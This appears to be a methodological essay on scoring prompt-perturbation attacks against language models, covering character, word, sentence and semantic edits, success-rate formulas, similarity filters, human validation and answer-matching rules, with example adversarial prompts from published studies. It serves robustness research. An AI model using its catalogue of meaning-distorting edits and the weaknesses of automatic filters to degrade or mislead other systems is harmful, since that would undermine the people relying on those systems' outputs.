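# How to decide whether a prompt-perturbation attack has succeeded in classification, translation and code generation

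## What a prompt-perturbation attack is and what has to be decided

A prompt-perturbation attack is a small edit to a large language model's prompt that should leave the task unchanged but makes the model's output worse. The edit may be a typo, a synonym, a stray phrase or a rewording. Researchers use such edits to find out how much a model's performance depends on the exact wording of a request. Many report an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of inputs on which the edit spoiled the output. The ASR depends on the rule used to tell a spoiled output from an acceptable one, and researchers have used quite different rules for classification, translation and code generation.

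Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark covering eight language tasks, started from instructions such as "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to {}", where the braces are a slot for a program to fill in. Seven attack methods produced these versions of it:

| Level | Method | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructor" becomes "instructorr", "answer" becomes "answers" |
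| Character | DeepWordBug | "instructor" becomes "iestructor", "answer" becomes "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | "instructor" becomes "prof", "answer" becomes "address" |
| Word | BertAttack | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| Sentence | CheckList | the random string "KjPJJ2a7RB" follows "related to" |
| Sentence | StressTest | "and false is not true" follows "related to" |
| Semantic | Translation into English | the whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of {}." |

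Character-level edits add, delete, repeat, replace or swap letters. Word-level edits replace words with synonyms or with words that a language model predicts for that position. Sentence-level edits leave the original words unchanged and add irrelevant text, either ten random letters and digits or a truism. For the semantic level, Zhu and colleagues wrote prompts in six languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French, and translated them into English so that the wording carries traces of the original language.

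Some of these edits change the prompt's meaning more than others. TextFooler's version changes the task to calculating an address. The semantic version drops the mention of a mathematics instructor, though the request is arguably the same and plainer. Zhu and colleagues had people check whether a sample of the edits kept the meaning. They said they wanted to imitate the mistakes of ordinary users, so an "attack" in this sense can happen without anyone intending harm.

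Other researchers classify edits differently. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses three levels, and its sentence level includes translating a prompt into another language and back, which would be closer to a semantic edit in PromptRobust. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts edits into changes to words, added context such as a persona, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, and paraphrases. Tran's software library *perturber* (2026) lists 68 edits in 11 families. Tran also points out that researchers tend to program their own version of an edit for each study, and that these small differences make robustness figures from different studies hard to compare, even apart from how outputs are scored.

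A doubled space can matter because a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an edit that a person would skim over can change the token sequence. This explanation is probably incomplete, since Tran also shows that swapping easily confused words can turn a right answer wrong without changing the number of tokens. Larger models still have the problem. Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level edit on each benchmark lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to a minimum.

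### Instructions, samples and edits

Zhu and colleagues write the input to a model as $[P, x]$: an instruction $P$ followed by a sample $x$, the particular item to which the instruction applies. In the example above, $P$ is the sentence about the mathematics instructor and $x$ is one mathematics problem. Let $f$ be the model, $\delta$ the edit and $y$ the reference, meaning the accepted label, answer, translation or program for $x$. Then $f([P, x])$ is the clean output and $f([P+\delta, x])$ is the perturbed output. Zhu and colleagues define an attack on the instruction as a search for the edit that solves

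$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f([P+\delta, x]),\, y\big)$$

where $D$ is a dataset of samples with their references, $C$ is the set of permitted edits, and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the reference. The formula says what to search for. It does not say when the search has succeeded, because a loss can creep upward while the answer stays right. For that an evaluator needs a success rule, a stated test that decides whether one edit counts as a successful attack.

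The sum over $D$ also matters, because an edited instruction affects every sample it is used with. Older attacks on language systems edit one sample at a time. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier labelled the film-review snippet "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model which misunderstands the instruction may fail on every sample. In its example of a sentiment-classification instruction, a character-level attack turns "Evaluate" into "Evaluane" and "classify" into "clahsify", while a word-level attack turns "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". The paper forbids any change to the class labels "positive" and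 "negative", which is sensible because an edited label could change what the right answer looks like.

Instruction edits also complicate the counting. For each model, PromptRobust's sentiment task pairs 872 samples with 84 edited instructions (seven attacks on twelve original prompts), which makes 73,248 outputs to score. Each edited instruction is shared by 872 outputs and can spoil up to all of them, so the outputs are not independent trials.

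### Any wrong output, or a chosen one

The terms used to describe attacks and their success come from work on image classifiers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines a targeted adversarial example as an input close to the original that the classifier assigns to a label $t$ chosen by the attacker. An untargeted example only has to be given any incorrect label. Which of the two matters depends on the setting. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that the makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

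Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*) compare two wrong translations of "good morning". They consider "fish bicycle", which is only nonsense, far less serious than "attack them". An untargeted success rule treats the two errors alike, so they also studied attacks that remove a chosen word from the translation or replace it with another chosen word. In one case, misspelling the German word for psychotherapist made the system describe a man as a psychopath.

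Most prompt-perturbation studies are untargeted, meaning that any wrong output counts as a success. They therefore need a definition of "wrong" that is stricter than "different". *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018), which attacked translation and summarization systems, left out the goal of merely changing the output because it was trivial. The method could achieve it every time, and the only change might be to a "the" or an "a". The paper set harder goals, such as an output that shares no words with the original or one that contains a chosen keyword.

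### Why free text makes success harder to define

Two mechanical checks are enough to decide whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, such as 8/255 of its range, and succeeds if the classifier then gets the image wrong. The classifier outputs exactly one label from a finite list, whereas a language model can output almost any text.

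If a model has to multiply 7 by 8, the reference is 56. After an edit to the instruction, the model might print "fifty-six", which is correct. It might also print "7 × 8 = 56, so the answer is 65", set out the correct working but stop before the result, or decline to answer. An evaluator who accepts only the exact string "56" will mark "fifty-six" as an error and record a false success, meaning an attack counted as successful although the output is acceptable. An evaluator who searches for "56" anywhere in the output will accept the answer that ends in 65 and record a missed success, meaning an attack counted as a failure although the output is wrong.

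The same difficulties appear in published results. *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes an attack meant to make a system mistranslate the English word "working". The attack appeared to succeed when the translation was checked against a single Chinese reference for that word, but the system had used another Chinese word that was a valid translation in the new sentence. In PromptRobust, one edited instruction led a model to answer a positive-or-negative question with "None of the above choices".

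Format may explain some startling scores as well. With clean instructions, a model called Dolly scored 0.53% on PromptRobust's test of whether two questions are duplicates, a task with only two labels. A program that printed the same label every time would do far better, so Dolly was presumably printing something other than a label on most questions. And when Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentiment instructions edited by BertAttack, together with samples that were themselves adversarial, its accuracy was exactly zero. The accuracy figure alone cannot separate a model that misjudged every sentence from one that answered in a form the scorer did not accept. (A scorer is whatever applies the success rule: a string match, a metric, a set of tests, another model or a person.)

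Classification, translation and programming problems come with references or tests, so I think Rando and colleagues' conclusion that success has become subjective for language models is too strong for these tasks.

The remaining difficulty is recognising an acceptable answer whatever its form. For attempts to obtain forbidden content, the question is instead whether the output is harmful, which a reference answer cannot settle. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), early work on these attempts scored outputs with string matching or human labels, and later work has mostly used model judges.

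### The decisions an evaluator has to make

Morris and colleagues built their software so that the success rule, which they call the goal function, is separate from the edits, the limits on them and the search. A researcher can therefore turn TextFooler from an attack on classifiers into an attack on translation systems by replacing only the goal function.

*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three different success rules. On classification-style tasks, an attack succeeded if the output no longer contained the correct answer. On translation, it succeeded if the output scored below 20 on BLEU, a measure of the word sequences an output shares with a reference. On code generation, the paper used GPT-4o to judge whether the program was correct. No common standard requires these rules, and other researchers use different ones. Any attack success rate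 therefore depends on several decisions.

An evaluator must first identify the eligible inputs, which are those the model handled acceptably before the edit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that if an image classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who may pick the easiest wrong label does not need to change the image in the other 20% of cases. Zheng and colleagues calculated their success rate over all samples, not just eligible ones. Their control group, in which the edits touched no meaningful part of the prompt, showed average success rates of 54% to 61% before any filtering of the edits, and many of those inputs may well have failed without an edit. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a success rate designed to exclude questions the model could not answer before the attack.

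The edit must also leave the task unchanged. If "calculate the address" means something different from the original prompt, a strange answer isn't evidence that the model is fragile. The risk is greater in code generation, because a typo in the wrong place can break the program the model has to complete. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) avoids this by confining typos to the docstring, the plain-language description inside the code.

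The next decision is which scorer to use and what it should compare. The BLEU goal in TextAttack compares the perturbed output with the model's original output, so it measures change, whereas a comparison with a reference measures error. The two can give different results when the original output was poor or the perturbed output is a good paraphrase.

When the scorer returns a number, someone has to choose a threshold for success. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, a translation with a BLEU score of 19.9 is a successful attack and one with 20.1 is a failed one, though no reader could tell them apart. For Ebrahimi and colleagues, a high BLEU score meant success, because their attack was supposed to remove one word and leave the rest intact, and they scored the result against a translation with only that word missing. They plotted the success rate across a range of thresholds instead of relying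 on a single value.

The number of tries matters as much as the threshold. Agrawal and colleagues' search tries edits until it reaches a query limit, keeping the most damaging one at each step. For PromptRobust, producing one adversarial instruction took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. A success rate obtained this way reflects the worst edit the search could find and is a poor guide to the effect of a user's next typo. Even without a long search, the gap between the best and average strategies can be wide. On medical questions put to GPT-4o, Zheng and colleagues report a success rate of 65.0% for their best perturbation strategy and 53.6% for the average one.

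Finally, the evaluator has to combine the results. Average accuracy can hide an edit's effect, because an edit can repair answers as well as break them. Tran found that swapping easily confused words changed around fifty answers per model on a set of science questions, but left accuracy almost unchanged for every model tested. Averages across tasks can mix rates that measure different things. Zheng and colleagues report attack success rates of 81% for translation and 66% for code, but the first counts translations below a BLEU threshold and the second counts programs that GPT-4o judged incorrect.

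## Which inputs count, and whether the edit kept the task the same

The attack success rate should cover eligible inputs only, since an edit cannot spoil an output that was already wrong. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) defines the rate this way. In the notation used above, and for a task with one right label per sample, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f([P, x]) = y\big]\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[f([P+\delta, x]) \neq y\big]}{\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[f([P, x]) = y\big]}$$

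where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The lower sum counts the samples that the model got right with the clean prompt. The upper sum counts the samples in that group that the model got wrong after the edit. For translations and programs, the evaluator replaces "equals $y$" with whatever test of acceptability suits the task, and applies the same test before and after the edit.

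### One experiment, several success rates

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit to the instruction, 20 of the right answers become wrong and 10 of the wrong ones become right.

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong before the edit | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The edit overturns 20 of the 80 right answers, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. Accuracy falls only 10 points, from 80% to 70%, because the edit also corrects 10 wrong answers. Accuracy measures how well the model does with the edited prompt, while the ASR measures how often the edit overturned a right answer.

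*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) counts the same 20 broken answers but divides by all 100 inputs, which gives 20%. This rate cannot exceed the model's accuracy before the edit, so it makes weak models look more robust than they are. If a second model gets only 40 of the 100 inputs right and the edit breaks 20 of those answers, both models score 20%, although the first lost a quarter of its right answers and the second lost half.

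Counting every wrong output after the edit has the opposite effect. In the example it gives 30/100, or 30%, because it includes 10 answers that were already wrong before the edit. The inflation grows as the model gets weaker. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and the edit changes nothing, this rate is 60% while the true ASR is zero. This makes the rates in Zheng and colleagues' control group hard to interpret. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that take in sound and video, excludes inputs the model already got wrong so that baseline errors do not inflate the result.

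Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark of edited sentences, print a formula that divides by the indicator for each sample separately. A program that implements it as printed would divide by zero whenever the model was wrong before the edit. They presumably meant the ratio of two sums shown above.

Counting only eligible inputs creates two problems. First, each model has a different set of eligible inputs, and a weak model's set probably contains the easier questions. An evaluator comparing two models can count only the questions both got right, or publish the four cells of the table for each model. Second, the set can become very small. On PromptRobust's duplicate-question task, Dolly would have about five eligible inputs out of 1,000, so a single broken answer would move its ASR by roughly 20 points. Zhu and colleagues dropped Dolly and two other models from their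 attack experiments because those models did so badly with clean prompts.

They also wrote ten instructions of each kind and attacked the three that scored best. This makes sense if the aim is to start from a working prompt, but it may exaggerate the effect of the edits. The best of ten instructions probably scored well partly because it happened to suit the model and the samples, so a harmless rewording would tend to score a little lower too. Scoring a few harmless rewordings alongside the attacks would show how much of the drop comes from this selection.

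*PivotAttack* (2026) excludes inputs that a language model refused to answer. This is right if the model refused the clean prompt, because the input was never eligible. If the model refused only after the edit, the user has lost an answer the model used to give, so it seems better to count the attack as a success. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* includes refusals among the ways its successful attacks made models fail. Suppose 5 of the 20 broken answers in the example are refusals. Excluding them lowers the ASR from 20/80 (25%) to 15/75 (20%).

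### When the edit changes the right answer

The formula uses the same reference $y$ before and after the edit, so it assumes that the edit has not changed the right answer. If it has, a changed output is not evidence that the model is fragile. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from film reviews. A classifier labelled "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" negative. TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and the classifier switched to positive. The attack counts as successful because the reference is still "negative", but a reader could reasonably take "just memorable" as faint praise. If so, the classifier was right to change its label, and the attack should not count as a success.

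To keep the task the same, researchers usually require the edit to preserve meaning, but that is not quite the same as preserving the right answer. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the right label. More often, an edit changes the meaning but not the right answer, as when it drops a detail such as the mathematics instructor in PromptRobust's example.

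When a task has labels, an evaluator can check directly whether an edit changed the correct label. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) rewrites factual claims using 23 persuasion techniques and compares a human verdict on each rewritten claim with the original label. The study excluded every technique that kept the label in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining fifteen kept it in 90.22% of cases. Reversals were rare, and most failures were claims that had become too vague to judge.

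Labels can't be used to judge edits in translation, because changing the source sentence also changes what a good translation would be. One rule compares the damage to the source with the damage to the translation. An edit to an instruction leaves the samples and their references unchanged, and the test is whether a competent reader would still carry out the same task.

### Automatic filters and what gets past them

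Most attack programs reject some edits automatically while they search. Zhu and colleagues adapted the filters that came with TextAttack and set these limits:

| Attack | What the edit must satisfy |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Edit distance of at most 30 |
| TextBugger | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| BertAttack | Sentence similarity of at least 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Word similarity of at least 0.6 and sentence similarity of at least 0.84 |

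Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Limiting it can prevent wholesale rewriting, but a small edit can still change the meaning. Turning "max" into "min" takes two substitutions, and adding "not" to a sentence takes four insertions, including the space. A limit of 30 is very loose for a short prompt. The instruction "Compute the result of {}." is 25 characters long, so an attack could replace all of it and stay within the limit. DeepWordBug's prompts stay readable mainly because the attack makes only typos.

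A limit on the share of words changed has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level edits that altered more than 15% of the words. Replacing "hardly" with "just" in an eight-word sentence alters 12.5% of the words and would pass.

Sentence similarity is meant to measure how close two sentences are in meaning. A trained model called an encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers that defines a direction in space. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and it equals 1 when they coincide. Zhu and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose best-known weakness is antonyms. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work which found that the encoder barely reacts to them. The paper also shows an attack changing "this silly film" to "this wonderful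 film" inside a longer review. The encoder probably reacts so little because opposites appear in much the same kinds of sentence, and because one word among twenty shifts the sentence's direction only slightly.

Word similarity works the same way on single words. TextFooler uses word vectors that researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart, which should rule out swapping "silly" and "wonderful". Much then depends on the minimum similarity required. TextFooler originally set it at 0.5, and Zhu and colleagues raised it to 0.6, which still allowed "address" to replace "answer".

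Recent studies often ask a language model to judge the edit, which also has problems. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations*, two people checked a model judge on 150 examples. The judge's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.68 and 0.64 on whether the edited question meant the same as the original, and 0.80 and 0.86 on whether the answer contained a hallucination. At least in that study, judging the edit was harder than judging the output. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a checker built on a Llama model rated many of one attack's edited texts as highly similar to the originals, even though these texts were much shorter and kept only fragments of the originals.

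*LBA* (2026) has GPT-4o classify the edited text and reports how often its label matches the original label. This is more relevant than a similarity score because it tests whether the right answer has stayed the same. However, a mismatch may mean either that the edit changed the right answer or that it made GPT-4o misclassify the text too.

An evaluator also has to decide how to count edits that fail the filter. *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) restores the original text whenever an edit changes too many words or scores too low on similarity. The input stays in the count, and if it was eligible, the attack on it normally counts as a failure. Suppose an attack edits 100 eligible inputs, the filter rejects 40 of the edits, and 30 of the other 60 break the answer. Restoring the originals gives an attack success rate of 30%, while leaving out the 40 inputs gives 50%. Readers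 need to know which rate a study reports, because the first measures how often the attack produces a usable edit, while the second measures how often the model fails on edits that passed the filter.

### How far success rates fall under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues tested how much of the success of well-known attacks depended on lenient filters. They took 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset and showed each edit, next to the original, to ten paid workers. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 4 ("agree") for a valid edit, but TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and edits from another attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70.

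The wording of the question mattered. Earlier studies had asked people how similar two sentences were. People tend to call sentences with mostly the same words similar, even if one different word reverses the meaning.

The team then used human ratings to choose new cut-offs for TextFooler. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and required a sentence similarity of 0.98, using a different encoder from the one in PromptRobust, so that only the word figure is comparable. They also added a grammar checker. With these limits the average rating rose to about 4, and the success rate against BERT, a language model from 2018 that they had trained as a classifier, collapsed on all five datasets. They also removed one limit at a time to see which mattered most:

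| Dataset | Original filters | Stricter filters | Stricter, without the word limit | Stricter, without the sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
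| MNLI (the same task on more varied text) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

Word similarity did most of the work. Removing the grammar checker made a difference of less than two points on every dataset.

Some of the lost successes may have been valid, because a strict cut-off also rejects good edits. One rejected edit changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which many readers would accept. The stricter rates are therefore closer to a lower bound on how often valid synonym swaps can succeed against BERT than to an estimate of it, and they do not cover paraphrases or typos. But the original rates clearly include many edits that people did not think preserved the meaning.

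The choice of filter can reverse the ranking of two attacks. TextFooler's developers had reported a higher success rate for it than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters, GeneticAttack succeeded more often, with rates of 95.0% against 91.1% under lenient limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser limits. Comparing any two published success rates requires ruling out this explanation.

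The 2023 study by Wang, Wang and colleagues found a smaller fall with different limits, which included a ban on changing names and pronouns. TextFooler's success dropped from 89.8% to 31.4% on single review sentences but only from 98.7% to 76.0% on full IMDB reviews. Two people then labelled the surviving edits, and their labels matched the reference 78.3% of the time, compared with 90.2% for unedited reviews. A baseline from unedited inputs is useful in any such study because people disagree with the reference on some of those too, so the edits may not account for all the disagreement.

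### What people accept and reject

PromptRobust checked its edits in a fairly small study, in which five evaluators each compared 100 edited instructions with the originals and judged whether the two meant the same. Zhu and colleagues left out sentence-level edits, reasoning that these only add text to an instruction. They report that the evaluators found at least 85% of the edits acceptable, but they also describe 85% as an average over evaluators and attacks. If it is an average, some attacks may have had a lower rate.

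The evaluators accepted an instruction for judging grammar in which "tool" became "Lool" and "decide" became "deciRe". They rejected an edit to an instruction that told the model to choose between "positive" and "negative" to describe an excerpt's sentiment. The edited version told it to "pause" between the two words to describe the excerpt's "thoughtful". More surprisingly, they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer" as a substitute for "Resolve the following mathematical question", perhaps because the intention was easy to guess.

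Edits that change the task are more likely than others to change the output, so the acceptance rate for all edits can overstate the share of successes that are genuine. Suppose that 85 of 100 edits are valid, 40 of the 100 succeed, and all 15 invalid edits are among the successes. The success rate for valid edits is then 25/85, or 29%, instead of 40%. People therefore have to review the successful edits separately, as they did in the study by Morris and colleagues.

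Zhu and colleagues repeated their analysis without the prompts that people had rejected. The average relative fall in score went from 31% to 29% for TextFooler and from 33% to 31% for BertAttack, which suggests that invalid edits explain little of the fall. However, the averages for the two sentence-level attacks also changed, from 12% to 16% and from 11% to 13%, even though nobody had judged those edits. The two analyses must also differ in some other way, which weakens the comparison.

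*Adversarial GLUE* involved far more human checking. Wang and colleagues applied 14 kinds of attack and test to standard language tasks, and five annotators reviewed each automatically generated edit that had survived the earlier filters. An edit passed if at least four of the five agreed on a label and the majority label matched the original. The paper's summary puts the share of edits that change the meaning or mislead people at around 90%, a striking figure that its detailed results do not support. For film-review sentiment, averaged over five word-level attacks, 100 successful edits met the following fates:

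| Stage | Edits removed (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Failed to fool two other models | 61.5 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 8.1 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9 |
| Survived | 10.4 |

Most of the removals happened before any person saw the edit. An edit that fools one model but not two others may be valid, and an evaluator testing that one model would want to count it. Only about 22 edits reached the annotators, who rejected 12 of them, or 53%. The same calculation for the other four tasks gives between 58% and 71%. People rejected more than half of the word-level edits they saw on every task, which is still a serious problem for any success rate that ignores validity.

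How often the annotators rejected an edit depended heavily on its type. On the sentiment task, they rejected about 22% of the TextBugger typos that reached them and about 63% of TextFooler's word substitutions. Readers can usually tell which word a typo replaced, but a poor synonym gives them no sign of the original.

Human reviewers can reject harmless edits and accept ones that change the correct answer. On unedited examples, the annotators' majority vote matched the official label 95% of the time for sentiment but only 85% for MNLI, so some of the edits they rejected may have been harmless. One item in *Adversarial GLUE* that passed review began as two questions about learning mixed martial arts (MMA), the first at age 26 and the second at 24, with the label "not equivalent". The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?". The two questions now ask nearly the same thing, but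 the benchmark still counts "equivalent" as wrong.

### When the output ought to change

Some small edits are supposed to change the output. If a programming problem asks for the largest value and an edit changes "max" to "min", a model that returns the same program as before has made a mistake. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this with 50 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They edited each problem in three ways, in up to ten cumulative steps:

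- *Deletion* removed a tenth of the words at each step.
- *Jargon* replaced an ordinary term with an obscure technical one, such as "characters" with "phonemes".
- *Reversal* swapped a single word that determines the task, such as "max" for "min".

They ran each version with the original function name, which often describes the task, and again with the neutral name "solved". Six models took part: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three models that reason at length before answering (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro). To save money, the reasoning models received only the jargon and reversal edits with the neutral name. The experiment produced 11,853 generations, and Ismailov and Asanova ran the programs on the tests for the original, unedited problems. The shares that still passed were:

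| Edit | Original function name | Neutral function name |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 85% | 65% |
| Jargon | 56% | 46% |
| Reversal | 46% | 34% |

With the original function name, 46% of the programs written after a reversal still solved the old problem. Reasoning did not help. After jargon edits, the reasoning models were 4 points more likely than their counterparts to return a program that passed the old tests, and after reversals there was no clear difference. An ordinary attack study would count the 54% of programs that failed the old tests as successful attacks, so the model that responded most to the reversed word would appear to be the most fragile.

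Ismailov and Asanova describe the 54% as generations that reacted to the change, but this is probably an overcount. The models already failed between 8% and 15% of the unedited problems, so some of those programs would have failed anyway. A program that fails the old tests may solve the new problem or neither problem, and the old tests cannot distinguish the two cases.

A pass is ambiguous too. A language model wrote the reversals, and Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some of the new problems may be compatible with the old tests. The edited text can also contradict an unchanged function name, and a programmer might reasonably trust the name. The jargon edits are even harder to judge, because all six models treated "non-space phonemes" as ordinary characters and still split the text at spaces, which many people would consider the sensible reading.

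Ismailov and Asanova write that models coped with losing 90% of the prompt. As they describe the method, however, each step removes 10% of the *remaining* words, so ten steps remove about 65%. In either case, a model that still solves a problem without most of its description must be relying on the function name, other leftover cues or its memory of a well-known exercise. Whether that counts as robustness depends on whether the remaining words still specify the task. If they don't, no single program is correct, and asking for clarification would be better than producing code that passes the tests. The experiment couldn't credit a request for clarification because it required code in every case.

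## Classification and question answering: checking whether the answer appears in the output

After selecting eligible inputs and confirming that the edit left the task unchanged, an evaluator must decide whether the perturbed output is wrong. In classification and question answering, the reference is short, such as "positive" or "Barbara McClintock", so a program can search for it. Zheng and colleagues used the simplest such search, a containment check, which accepts an output if the reference appears anywhere in it. This check takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same text. Its accuracy depends on how the labels are spelled and how long the outputs are, and an edit to the prompt can change the output length.

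### From output to verdict

*A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) describes a fairly complete scoring procedure. The study tested whether well-known additions to prompts, such as "Let's think step by step", improve reasoning, using six models and 750 hand-picked tasks. Every prompt told the model to write its final answer after four hash signs. After removing punctuation, a program compared the text following the hash signs, or the whole output if the model had left them out, with the reference answer. On multiple-choice questions, the program also checked whether the model gave one of the wrong options, and on true-or-false questions it accepted variants such as "Yes" for "True". GPT-4o judged the answers that these rules could not settle, and the researchers double-checked the results by hand.

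The search for wrong options is worth copying, because it separates an output that gives a wrong answer from one that gives no recognisable answer. In outline, a scorer built this way looks like this:

```
verdict(output, accepted, rivals):
    if is_refusal(output):        return "refusal"
    text  = part after the answer marker, or the whole output
    text  = normalise(text)
    hit   = matches(text, accepted)    # the reference and its aliases
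    rival = matches(text, rivals)      # the other labels or options
    if hit and not rival:         return "right"
    if rival and not hit:         return "wrong"
    return "unclear"                   # both or neither: read it

a reader turns each "unclear" into "right", "wrong" or "unusable"
success = clean is "right" and perturbed is not "right"
```

An open question has no fixed list of alternative answers to check for, so most evaluators count any output that lacks the reference answer as wrong. This saves them from reading the outputs but marks some correct answers as errors.

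Normalising usually means putting the text in lower case and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces, so that "The U.S.A." and "usa" match. It has to come after extraction, because stripping punctuation would also delete the hash signs. Normalising can also damage answers. Removing articles deletes the answer "A" to a multiple-choice question, and removing all punctuation turns 3.5 into 35 and −4 into 4. Blank outputs need their own rule, because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every other string. A blank output may therefore pass a check that also accepts answers found inside the reference.

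*The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of matching an answer to a reference. Exact matching requires the two to be equal. Alias matching also accepts other listed names for the same thing. "Fuzzy" matching is a containment check, which looks for the reference or any alias inside the answer. A containment check can accept a match anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word (a substring match), or only match whole words. The table shows how each rule would treat some invented answers to a question about where a law applies, with "United States" as the reference and "U.S.A." and "America" as aliases. Both containment columns include the aliases.

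| Output | Is it right? | Exact | Alias | Substring | Whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the U.S.A." | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| "It applies across the United States." | Yes | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "All fifty states" | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| "Louisiana, United States" | No | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| "Jerusalem" | No | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

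Substring matching accepts "Jerusalem" because it contains the letters "usa". Whole-word matching prevents that error but still accepts "Louisiana, United States". All four rules reject "All fifty states".

### Labels that contain other labels

In one PromptRobust task, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical and is instructed to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Because "unacceptable" contains "acceptable", a substring check still finds the reference "acceptable" when an edit to the prompt changes the model's answer to "unacceptable", and it wrongly counts the attack as a failure. The check detects the opposite change, so it misses errors only when the reference is "acceptable".

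Suppose a test set has 70 acceptable and 30 unacceptable sentences, and with the clean prompt a model labels 60 of the 70 and 20 of the 30 correctly. An edit to the prompt then flips 15 of the 60 and 5 of the 20, so the ASR is 20 out of 80 eligible inputs, or 25%. The substring check counts 90 eligible inputs, because "unacceptable" contains "acceptable" and all 70 acceptable sentences therefore pass whichever label the model printed. It detects only the 5 flips from "unacceptable" to "acceptable", which gives an ASR of 5/90, or about 6%. The check would also mark every answer correct for a model that always printed "unacceptable".

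The scoring formula used by Zhu and colleagues avoids this error by counting a classification as correct only when the predicted label equals the reference. But the formula assumes that a program has already turned each output into a label, and the same error can occur in that step. Whole-word matching stops the program from finding "acceptable" inside "unacceptable", but it still finds "equivalent" inside "not equivalent", which are the labels for pairs of questions or sentences. For these labels, the program should look for the longer one first and delete it from the text before looking for the shorter one.

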